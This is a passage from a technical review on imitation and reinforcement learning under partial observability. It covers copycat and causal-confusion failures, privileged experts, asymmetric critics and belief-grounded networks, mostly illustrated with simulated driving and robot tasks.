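Hand-written rules contributed to the safety of the glucose controller. A rule-based teacher chose its doses early in training, and fixed rules withheld insulin when glucose was clearly too low or falling dangerously. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the history, the risk limit and the number of reward networks, but did not report results without these rules. The controller also had information from before its 24-minute window, because it received a running estimate of how much earlier insulin was still active, and insulin can act for hours.

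The researchers measured a safety cost directly in two simulated navigation tasks. On the first, risk gating reduced the cost from 110 to 37 compared with PPO, but also cut the reward from 11.4 to 5.4. The belief planner had a cost of 102 and a slightly negative reward, another sign that it was working poorly. Some other safety methods had even lower costs than risk gating, mostly because they achieved little or nothing.

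Liu and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best safe policy as the window grows and the training data increase, if its penalty is set correctly. The proof assumes that old observations lose their relevance exponentially fast. The parked van example violates that assumption, as it did the similar condition of Golowich and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also state that a near-term risk estimate cannot in general replace a full belief, and recommend it for problems where the decision depends mainly on short-term danger.

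The prediction has to reach at least as far ahead as the car needs to react. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs one second of warning at 25 mph and about 2.1 seconds at 60 mph. A network that predicts collisions only one second ahead would rate the faster car's speed as safe until it was too late to stop. A longer horizon would solve that case, but some actions commit a machine for much longer. A car that follows a lorry into a narrow one-way tunnel may be in no danger for the next ten seconds, yet have no way out if traffic ahead stops and smoke starts to fill the tunnel.

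## Why can more history make an imitating policy worse?

Many engineers give the policy its past frames and let training find what is useful in them, which avoids the work of maintaining a belief. In imitation learning, policies trained this way have often done worse than memoryless ones, even though past frames can only add information.

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested this in a simulator built on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two otherwise identical networks learned to drive by imitating an expert, but only one received the car's recent path. The results below are as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine reproduced them in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019).

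| Measure | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history had lower perplexity on new recordings, meaning it predicted the expert's actions better, yet it collided almost twice as often. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the pattern, because an overfitted network would do worse on new recordings.

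### Repeating the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain such results with the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. Suppose the recording lasts a minute, at ten frames a second. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only on the frame where the expert sets off, one of 600, so it is 99.8% accurate. When this policy drives, it repeats its own previous action, which was to brake, so the car never moves.

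Wen and colleagues expect this *copycat problem* when the expert's actions change slowly and the history reveals the last action. Two consecutive frames usually reveal it because they show whether the car was moving. A memoryless policy sees only one frame, which often doesn't show this, so it cannot learn the shortcut of repeating the last action.

Driving easily meets the first condition. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 hours of simulated driving and found almost no change between consecutive actions in 69% of cases. It also describes the more dangerous version of the red-light example. When a pedestrian steps into view, the expert would brake at once, but the copycat car brakes late or not at all. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) warns of a similar failure at stop signs. A network may learn to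 stop only if its past motion already shows the car slowing down, and then it never stops when it drives by itself.

Wen and colleagues looked for the problem in six simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They hid the velocities and gave each imitator two consecutive observations. Then they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. In all six bodies, its error was lower on the imitator's actions than on the expert's, by a factor ranging from about 3 for the running HalfCheetah to almost 40 for the humanoid. The imitators were repeating themselves much more than the expert. One walker fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move.

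History still helped in most of these tests. The table shows the average reward per episode and the results of a remedy explained below.

| Body | One observation | Two observations | Two, with remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
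| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

In five of the six bodies, policies given two observations did better than policies given one, so the copycat problem usually reduced the benefit of the extra history without cancelling it. Whether history helps overall probably depends on how much a single frame leaves out, which was a lot here because the velocities were hidden.

### When an effect looks like a cause

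De Haan and colleagues describe a broader problem, *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. For example, a camera image might show both a pedestrian in front of the car and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict the expert's braking very well from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered would have to use the pedestrian instead. The copycat problem is a common case of causal confusion, with the previous action in place of the light.

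To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. In Pong, imitators that saw the number predicted held-out expert actions better than imitators without it, but scored lower when they played.

More recordings of the expert cannot easily settle whether the light or the pedestrian is the right explanation, because both fit the recordings. Somebody has to change one of them and observe the result. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, so each subset gives a candidate policy. Ten inputs give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ candidates. They then searched for the right one, either by asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagreed or by letting candidates act and comparing their rewards. Letting candidates act is harmless in Pong, but on a road it would mean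 driving with policies that may ignore pedestrians.

### Removing the shortcut

*ChauffeurNet* hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network has to rely on other cues. Wen and colleagues instead try to remove the shortcut from the network's internal summary of the history. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from that summary, and reward the first network when the prediction is wrong. Removing everything about the previous action would also discard useful information, because the previous action often resembles the correct next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the first network is not rewarded for removing what the two actions have in common. A further penalty discourages unnecessary detail in the summary.

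The remedy raised the reward in every body. On the hopper, a version without the further penalty earned more than twice the reward of the plain imitator, although its error in predicting the expert's actions was more than ten times as large. A developer choosing between these two policies by prediction error would have picked the worse one.

On camera images, Wen and colleagues report no significant gain from the adversary, and Chuang and colleagues found that in dense simulated traffic a policy trained with it completed slightly fewer routes than one using plain history. Chuang and colleagues instead train a separate memory network to predict how much the action will change, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, rather than the action itself. Copying the last action always predicts a change of zero, so it does not help the network predict when the action changes. The policy then combines this memory with the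 current image.

In dense traffic, the single-frame policy completed 13 routes without a collision or timeout, the plain history-based policy completed 34, and the new method completed 52. Chuang and colleagues also took cases where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to continue, and replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The plain history-based policy then chose to stop in 41% of cases and the new method in 16%, so the new method still copied the car's apparent past behaviour, but much less often.

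### Demonstrations cover few of the possible histories

These remedies assume that engineers know which cue is misleading. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is that demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each grasp can succeed or fail, ten grasps have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and twenty have more than a million. A typical training set has a few hundred demonstrations from skilled operators who seldom fail. As soon as the robot misses a grasp in a way that no operator did, its history is unlike any in the training data, even if the current image looks familiar.

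Sobol Mark and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. In one task, the arm had to enter the password 1112134 on a grid of buttons. The digit just pressed does not determine the next one, since a 1 can be followed by a 1, a 2 or a 3. They measured success as the share of buttons pressed in the correct order.

Predicting longer sequences of actions helped. The researchers trained one policy to predict the next 10 actions and another to predict the next 50, then tested how accurately they could read the number of buttons pressed from each network's internal features. The readings were accurate for both policies on the expert's recordings. On the policies' own runs, the error increased 7.2-fold for the 10-action policy and 2.9-fold for the 50-action policy. A policy trained on 50 actions also did better when it carried out only 10 before predicting again, so the benefit came from training,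 not from acting for longer without looking. One likely reason is that repeating the last action is a good guess for the next moment but a poor one for a long sequence, in which the expert will probably do something new.

In the next experiment, the researchers trained the encoder, the part of the network that processes images, to report the number of buttons pressed so far, which the policy needs to know. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven possibilities, and success fell from 56% to 19%. The encoder had learned to recognise progress by signs that held only in the demonstrations. For example, the arm's position a few seconds earlier might reveal the count when every press succeeds, but not after a missed one.

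More demonstrations help only if they add the missing kinds of history. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that, as training data increased, a simulated car stopped and never moved again in a larger share of episodes. On a real robot that had to exchange two mugs, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that extra demonstrations at first made the plain history-based policy worse. With enough demonstrations, from five operators with different habits, that policy matched their own method.

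### Keeping only the key frames

That method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), shrinks the history so that fewer demonstrations can cover it. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks the robot's camera image once a second for a particular event, such as the gripper picking up a mug. The system keeps the first frame of each event and gives the policy only those frames and the current one. The policy therefore gets the same input whether the robot drops its spoon three times before adding sugar or succeeds immediately.

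The table shows results on a real two-armed robot, in per cent. Past-token prediction is a rival method described below.

| Task | Current frame only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find keys in one of six drawers | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Transfer exactly two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| Exchange two mugs | 0.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
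| Unstack and restack coloured pieces | 6.5 | 21.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Plain history did worse than no history on two of the four tasks. The memoryless policy repeatedly opened the same drawer, while the history-based policy sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. The figures for the coloured pieces are partial scores. BPP and past-token prediction each finished that task completely in only 2 of 18 trials.

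BPP requires someone to decide in advance which events matter. It also depends on the vision-language model, which sometimes misclassified an empty hand as a successful scoop, so the robot signalled completion too early. Each of the model's answers takes three to five seconds. That delay is acceptable for counting handfuls of marshmallows, but a car at 25 mph travels about 34 m in three seconds, three times its stopping distance under the earlier assumptions. A driving policy could use such key frames to remember that a cyclist went behind a bus some time ago, but not to react to a cyclist who has just emerged.

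*Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) cites the BPP result and also uses only part of the history. Its policy keeps an estimate of physical properties, such as an off-centre weight that the robot detected while lifting an object and must allow for at the next grasp.

### When past actions help

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that training a policy to remember its past actions can improve it, even though copying those actions is a suspected cause of failure. They repeated the predictability test of Wen and colleagues on two types of policy. Regression policies, which output a single best guess, were again more predictable from their past actions than the expert was. Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions, had the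 opposite problem, with actions that depended on the previous ones 10 to 100 times less than the expert's did.

A policy can therefore rely on its past actions too much or too little. Torne and colleagues correct for too little reliance by training the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, which forces it to retain them. On four real tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, this *past-token prediction* succeeded in 70% of trials on average. A policy without history succeeded in 15%, and a policy given history without past-token prediction had a success rate close to zero on three of the four tasks. Part of the failure with plain history may come from the training recipe, which froze the image encoder before the policy learned from long histories. When Sobol Mark and colleagues froze the encoder in their password task, success fell from 55.5% to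 43.5%.

The last action mostly shows what the robot was doing a moment ago, which encourages the policy to copy it, but a longer sequence of actions can show which stage of the task the robot has reached. Past-token prediction works when the past movements differ between stages, as they do when the robot exchanges mugs. It did not help in the drawer search, where the arm pulls back the same way after finding an empty drawer and after failing to grip the handle.

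*Remember what you did?* (2026) introduces CAMP, a method that gives the policy only a rough summary of past actions. A recurrent network receives the earlier images and actions and learns to reconstruct the whole path of the arm from 32 slow waves per dimension, which capture its overall shape but not the small movements. CAMP then replaces the network's memory with the closest of 128 stored codes, and the policy receives only that code and the current observation. With only 128 possible codes, the summary can hold little information about the exact last action.

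In a simulated task where the arm had to push a block into each of three goal areas once, CAMP succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 56% for the same type of policy without memory. Without the 128 codes, success fell to 60%. Leaving the memory unchanged after its initial training gave 80% success, while training it further to help choose actions gave 94%, even though its error in reconstructing the past rose from 0.35 to 1.46. The policy did better with a less accurate record of the past that distinguished the right situations than with a more accurate one.

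On a real robot, CAMP succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on each of three tasks where all four rival policies failed every time. Three rivals had no memory, and the fourth had memory but lacked the wrist camera and often failed to grasp objects precisely. The results therefore show that this memory is much better than none. They don't show whether it is better than key frames or past-token prediction. Like the HIDE tests, all these robot experiments measured success, not harm.

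### Training on the policy's own histories

The most direct way to train a policy on the histories it produces is to let it act during training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) show why this matters in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using a game in which one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one, but the imitator has to work it out from an unreliable signal after each pull.

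Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 99% of the time and the signal is right 80% of the time. The imitator pulls a lever at random, and the signal reports that it was wrong. The probability that this lever is nevertheless correct is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.06 .$$

But an imitator that has learned only from the expert's recordings treats the pull as if the expert had made it. The expert would choose this lever with probability 0.99 if it were correct and 0.0025 if another one were, so the calculation becomes

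$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.2}{0.99 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.0025 \times 0.8} \approx 0.96 .$$

The imitator pulls the same lever again, and each repetition adds more false evidence that the lever is correct. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion, because the agent takes its own actions as evidence about the task. In the experiments by Swamy and colleagues, some imitators were still pulling the lever they chose first after 2,000 attempts. Imitators that treated their past actions as their own matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

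DAgger is one way to train a policy on its own histories. The policy acts, and an expert labels each situation with the action the policy should have taken. On a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, Swamy and colleagues found that five steps of history made ordinary imitation worse but did not cause a similar drop with DAgger. In tests by Wen and colleagues, 1,000 queries to the expert raised the walker's reward to 2,170, compared with 592 for plain imitation from two observations. Swamy and colleagues also prove that such training can eventually match the expert's average performance if the history reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. Hitting a pedestrian while the car is still gathering information is not a recoverable mistake.

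Reinforcement learning also trains on the policy's own histories, and it rewards actions according to their consequences. A car that stays at a green light because it was braking a moment ago earns no reward for progress, so training makes that choice less likely. This is probably why the recurrent policies in the chemotherapy and Atari experiments could benefit from history even without an expert to correct them. *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* likewise predicts that the past path that harmed its imitating policy would be useful for reinforcement learning.

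However, less copying does not guarantee safer driving. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) gave the car new destinations in recorded traffic scenes, so that the same one-second history could call for a left turn, a right turn or driving straight on. They ran 9,096 such cases in a closed-loop simulator. The table shows the outcomes as percentages.

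| Training | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Stuck or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |

The imitating planner did not receive the destination. The simulator only picked whichever of the planner's six predicted paths ended nearest the goal, so imitation alone does not explain the planner's low success rate. Adding reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the runs in which the car made no useful progress, but collisions rose by almost half and the car left the road three times as often. Some of the increase may have occurred because the car attempted more manoeuvres, since a car that stays put has fewer chances to crash. When Zhou and colleagues made the penalties for collisions and leaving the road five times as large,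 the car left the road slightly less often, but its collision rate rose from 23.0% to 27.3%.

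## What goes wrong when the teacher sees more than the student?

DAgger needs an expert that can label every situation the policy gets into. Labelling is slow for a person, but a program inside a simulator can do it automatically and can read the exact position of every pedestrian from the simulator's memory. Such a program is a *privileged expert* because it uses information that the student, the policy it teaches, will not have on the road.

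Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) gave this method its usual name in *Learning by cheating*. They first trained an expert network on about four hours of simulated driving by a hand-written autopilot. The expert's input was an overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. They then trained a student to predict the same path as the expert from a single forward-facing camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Finally, they trained the student with DAgger, using the expert network to supply the labels.

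Training a student to imitate a privileged expert works well because it separates two difficult problems. The expert learns to drive without having to interpret images, and the student mainly has to learn to interpret them. On NoCrash, a simulated test in which a serious collision counts as a failure, the student's success rate in dense traffic was 18 percentage points above the previous best. Traffic infractions fell about tenfold or more in most conditions. A privileged expert can make a policy safer, as long as the student's camera shows what the expert is reacting to.

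### Averaging over what the student cannot see

Suppose the student receives identical images of a parked van. In 10% of cases a pedestrian is behind it, and the expert, which sees the pedestrian on its map, brakes to a stop. In the other 90% it drives past at 10 m/s. A student trained on squared error picks the speed $v$ that minimises

$$0.1\,(v-0)^2 + 0.9\,(v-10)^2 ,$$

which is 9 m/s, the average of the expert's speeds. A student that picks the expert's likeliest action drives at 10 m/s. So does one trained on absolute error, the measure that Chen and colleagues applied to their predicted paths, because absolute error is smallest at the median.

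A driver who cannot see behind the van might choose 5 m/s. The table compares the three speeds if a pedestrian steps out 4 m ahead, assuming the same 0.2 s reaction time and 7 m/s² braking as before.

| Speed | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | If a pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 25 | 5 | Stops after 2.8 m |
| 9 m/s | 9 | 1.8 | Hits at 7.1 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 10 | 1 | Hits at 8.5 m/s |

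The only safe speed, 5 m/s, has the largest error on both measures because the expert never drives at that speed. The expert always knows whether somebody is there, so it has no reason to. More demonstrations would not help, and neither would a better expert, because this one already acts perfectly on what it knows.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, proved a general version of this result. If a student learns to match the probabilities of the expert's actions, the best it can do is

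$$\hat\pi(a \mid b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $b(s)$ is the student's belief. Beside the van, this student brakes one time in ten, whether or not a pedestrian is there. The formula contains no rewards, so the student would do the same if a collision were a thousand times worse.

Warrington and colleagues tested such students in two small grid worlds where each step loses 2 points, reaching the goal gains 20 and hitting a hazard loses 100. In Frozen Lake, only the expert can see a patch of weak ice. The student copied the expert's habit of crossing the lake and scored −26.6 on average, whereas walking around it would have scored 4. The student's average corresponds to falling through on about a third of crossings.

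In Tiger Door, the student could press a button to reveal where the goal was. The expert already had this information, so it never pressed the button, and neither did the student. The student walked to one of the possible goals and scored −54 on average, as it would if it hit the hazard half the time. Pressing the button first would have earned 2. The scores in both tasks measure harm fairly directly because the hazard penalty dominates them.

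### When the student's own speed looks like evidence

A student that receives its speed or its past actions can make a second mistake. Like the imitators in the lever game, it takes its own behaviour as evidence about what is hidden. Suppose the expert brakes early in 95% of the cases where a pedestrian is behind the van and brakes late in the rest. In the expert's recordings, if the car is still doing 10 m/s close to the van, the probability of a pedestrian is only

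$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9} \approx 0.006 .$$

The lower probability is correct for the expert, whose speed depended on whether it saw a pedestrian. The student's speed does not depend on the pedestrian, so the probability that one is there is still 0.10 when the student arrives at 10 m/s. But a student trained only on the recordings uses the lower probability. If it is trained with squared error, its chosen speed rises from 9 to about 9.9 m/s.

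Real evidence then has less effect. Suppose a shadow beside the van is five times as likely to appear if somebody is there. Seeing the shadow should raise the probability that somebody is there from 10% to 36%, but a student that has already made the false inference reaches only 3%. The student can make this mistake without a long memory, because the current speed is enough to cause it.

*Shaking the foundations* traces the error to one factor in the calculation. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ the observation that follows, a model trained on recordings calculates

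$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the expert would take action $a$ if $\theta$ were true. It belongs in the formula when the expert acted, but has to be left out when the model acted without knowing $\theta$.

Recordings alone cannot in general teach a model to leave it out. Once the student's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the student's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact. *Shaking the foundations* points out that this would be true even if the data contained every possible sequence, so a solution needs either further assumptions or an expert that can respond to what the student does.

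Training on the student's own drives supplies such responses, and in the van example it brings the estimated probability back to 10%. But the student still averages the expert's actions. Swamy and colleagues write the corrected policy as those actions weighted by the correct probabilities, which again gives 9 m/s.

### Learning to search from an expert that never searches

When a wrong guess is harmless and informative, copying the expert can still teach the student to search usefully. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao et al., 2026) describes a household robot looking for an object that may be in one of three places, A, B or C. The student tries A and finds nothing. In the training cases that fit this history, the expert goes straight to B or to C, so the student learns to try one of those two. If it tries B and fails, the expert goes to C in all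 the remaining cases, so the student learns to go there next.

The ASTEROID method gives the student a record of its own earlier attempts and trains it to reproduce a complete new run by the expert. Labelling the student's attempts step by step, as DAgger does, tends to produce a student that wavers between possible locations. Across 11 environments, ASTEROID earned about twice the reward of other methods for the same amount of exploration. On a real robot working without vision, it raised success by 40% over standard copying.

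The method approximates *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one possible state from its belief and acts as if that state were true until it learns otherwise. This is an efficient way to search for a lost object. But beside the van, the agent would draw "nobody there" nine times in ten and drive past at 10 m/s. It would also be unlikely to press the button in Tiger Door, because pressing it is never the best action for an agent that knows where the goal is.

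### Showing the expert less

If the expert's extra information causes the problem, engineers can withhold some of it from the expert. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this with a rule-based expert for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The original expert braked for road users that the student's sensors could not detect. It also knew other vehicles' exact speeds and accelerations, so it could pass them safely with very small margins. A student that copies those margins using noisy sensor data is likely to misjudge some of them.

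The researchers changed the expert so that it plans around only the road users the student's camera can see, taking darkness and weather into account. It responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view. It also matches the speed of nearby traffic when that is below the posted limit, because the student often cannot see the speed signs.

The modified expert is also more cautious. It brakes for nearby visible hazards even when its precise calculations predict no collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

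They then trained the same student, a later version of TransFuser, on the same amount of data from each expert. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a perfect score is 100. Routes are about 2 km long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 m long in Bench2Drive.

| | Original expert | LEAD expert |
|---|---|---|
| Student's score, Longest6 v2 | 22.5 | 34.1 |
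| Student's score, Bench2Drive | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Expert's own score, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Expert's own score, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |

The student improved by about half on the long routes, although the new teacher scored the same as the old one. The gain on the short routes was small. The new teacher completed less of the long routes than the old one, 93% against 100%, so its equal score probably reflects fewer infractions.

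This is good evidence that an expert's own score poorly predicts how well it teaches, but weaker evidence about occlusion, because the researchers changed visibility, measurement precision and general caution together. Ma and colleagues had found that lower speed alone explained more than half of their planner's improvement, and *LEAD* reports no comparable test with speed held equal. The driving score also combines progress with many kinds of infraction, so a higher score does not show that injuries fell.

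Removing the pedestrian from the expert's view makes its demonstrations consistent, but the expert now drives past the van at 10 m/s in every case, which is too fast. Someone still has to write a rule for slowing down beside parked vans, as Luo and colleagues did for their demonstrations.

### Letting the expert adapt to the student

Warrington and colleagues automated this adjustment. Their method, A2D, alternates between training the student to imitate the expert and updating the expert to raise the reward of a student that imitates it. In Frozen Lake, the expert therefore learns to walk around the lake even though it can see the weak ice. A2D found the best policy for the student in both grid worlds, while ordinary reinforcement learning found it in neither within the same training limit. If the penalty for collisions were large enough, an expert trained this way would drive at a cautious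 speed beside the van whether or not somebody was there.

A2D cannot reuse an existing expert unchanged. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that the method needs an expert with trainable parameters, and that it trains this expert from scratch together with the student. Many driving experts, including the one in *LEAD*, consist of hand-written rules that training cannot adjust.

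### Extra information for the critic only

Another approach drops the expert and gives the hidden information to a *critic*. In many reinforcement learning methods, the critic is a second network that predicts how much reward will follow. Training compares each outcome with this prediction and makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted. Only the policy has to run on the finished machine, so the critic can use any information in the simulator.

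*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots this way, giving images to the policy and the exact state to the critic. Policies that copied an expert instead learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower reward. However, Baisero and Amato (2021) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that those images showed almost the whole workspace without occlusion.

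Baisero and Amato show that a critic which is given only the state can mislead a policy that has to gather information. In one of their tasks, Heaven-Hell, the agent reaches a fork where one branch leads to a reward and the other to a penalty. A priest elsewhere on the map can tell the agent which branch has the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is −1. At the fork, an agent that has visited the priest can expect 1, and an agent that has not can expect 0. The state is the same in both cases because it includes the positions of the agent and the reward but not what the agent has learned. If half of the agents at the fork have visited the priest, the critic predicts 0.5 for all of them, so its predictions give no credit for the visit.

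The remedy is to give the critic both the history $h$ and the state $s$. Baisero and Amato prove that its correct predictions then average out to the value the policy needs:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[V(h,s)\right].$$

No such equality holds in general for a critic that sees only $s$. Experiments compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each. The state-only critic was competitive on one task. The critic with both inputs did at least about as well as the others on all eight, and only agents trained with it solved the two Heaven-Hell tasks. The experiments measured reward in grid worlds and similar simulations.

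*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proves that the state and the policy's own memory are also enough for the critic, so it does not need a separate summary of the history. In a task where one agent chases another using vision, this simpler critic trained faster and gave better results. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) extends the idea to real robots, where additional sensors during training can replace a simulator's exact state.

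For the car, training on a reward has an advantage over copying the teacher because the reward includes collisions. A policy that passes the van at 9 m/s will sometimes hit a pedestrian in the simulator, and training then makes that speed less likely. This still depends on the simulator containing enough hidden pedestrians and on the size of the collision penalty.

### Training a network to report the belief

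The simulator can also teach the policy how uncertain it should be. Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, calculate the exact belief $b$ during training and require the policy's network to reproduce it from the history. They add a penalty to the usual reinforcement learning objective,

$$H(b,\hat b) = -\sum_s b(s)\,\ln \hat b(s),$$

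where $\hat b$ is the network's estimate. The penalty is smallest when the two agree. If the true chance of a pedestrian is 0.10, an estimate of 0.10 gives a penalty of 0.33, and an estimate of 0.01 gives 0.47. An expert's braking tells the network whether somebody is there in this particular case, which it cannot work out from the image. The belief tells it how likely that is, which it can. After training, the policy runs on its history alone, without the expensive belief calculation.

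One test of the belief-grounded network uses a robot finger that has to work by touch. Two bumps lie on a table, and the finger must push the right-hand one without moving the other. Because its first contact could be with either bump, the finger has to slide over both while relaxed and only then stiffen to push. On this and two other touch tasks, the belief-grounded network was the only method to reach a perfect success rate in simulation. The trained policies then succeeded in every trial on a real robot without further training.

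Critics with extra information helped little in these experiments. On three of four standard POMDPs, an agent with no privileged information did as well as agents whose critics saw the state or the belief, and all of these agents did badly on the touch tasks. Even a policy that received the exact belief as input did worse on the touch tasks than the belief-grounded network, so a correct belief can be difficult for a network to learn from.

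The method is easiest to apply to small problems. Nguyen, Daley and colleagues divided positions into a limited number of steps so they could calculate the belief. That calculation would be impossible for the 10¹⁸ combinations behind six parked vans. Approximating a separate belief for each van might work, but the network would then learn any errors in the approximations.

### When copying beats reinforcement learning

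Copying a privileged expert remains attractive because it is fast and because, in many tasks, the student can infer nearly everything the expert sees. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The expert received the full state. The student normally received the last three observations, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone received the same kind of input.

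When the three bodies responded predictably to commands, copying the expert with DAgger gave the best reward on all of them and took less computing time. Copying from the expert's recordings alone was competitive only on the walker. When the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Extra frames did not help the student that copied the expert, but they sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

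Song and colleagues explain the difference by how quickly the student can identify the state. They measure its remaining uncertainty as

$$1 - \max_s b(s),$$

averaged over the situations the student meets. If movements are predictable and most observations are informative, each new frame tends to narrow the belief, and this number soon approaches zero. The student then knows almost what the expert knows, so there is little left to average over. Motor noise creates new uncertainty at every step. Beside a parked van the number stays at 0.1 even if nothing moves, because no frame shows what is behind it. The good results for copying therefore do not carry over to a hazard that has been out of sight from the start.

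A student's uncertainty about the state matters less if the expert would do nearly the same thing in all the states that the student confuses. Song and colleagues found that an expert trained with more motor noise than the student would face was often a better teacher than one trained under the student's conditions. With the extra noise, the expert probably learned to avoid actions that only work with perfect knowledge. They measured reward for walking, not falls or injuries, and the benefit disappeared when the student's motors had no noise.

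## Which representations help with what is out of sight?

Most systems compress the history before they choose an action. The result may be a grid of the road, a list of detected road users, or a learned latent state of a few hundred numbers, such as Dreamer's. The policy can only use the information that remains. If the compression removes a parked van, no training method can teach the policy to slow down for it, whether the policy learns from a teacher or from rewards.

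### What a representation must keep apart

Merging two situations does no harm if the same action is best in both. A car beside a van can ignore whether the person behind it would be an adult or a child, because it should slow down for either. Merging situations that call for different actions creates aliasing, and Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate the least it can cost. Suppose one action is best with probability $p_1$, by a margin of at least $\Delta_1$, and another is best with probability $p_2$, by at least $\Delta_2$. Compared with a policy that sees the state, any policy that cannot tell the two cases apart loses on average at least

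$$\min(p_1\Delta_1,\; p_2\Delta_2).$$

With only two possible states and two actions, this is the exact loss of the best policy. In the earlier example, a pedestrian stepped out with probability 1%, the penalty for a collision was 1000 and the penalty for slowing down was 2. Slowing down is better by 998 if somebody steps out, and keeping speed is better by 2 if nobody does. The loss is the smaller of 0.01 × 998 = 9.98 and 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The blocked view therefore causes an average loss of 1.98, which no representation can reduce.

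A poor representation adds a further loss. Suppose one street in 20 has such a van, the other 19 have no hidden pedestrians, and the representation leaves out parked vehicles. The policy then receives the same input on all 20 streets, with an average risk of 0.05%. Slowing down is worthwhile only when the risk is above 0.2%, so the best policy for this input keeps its speed everywhere and hits a pedestrian once in 2,000 streets. Its average loss is 0.5 per street, compared with 0.1 for a policy that slows down only at vans.

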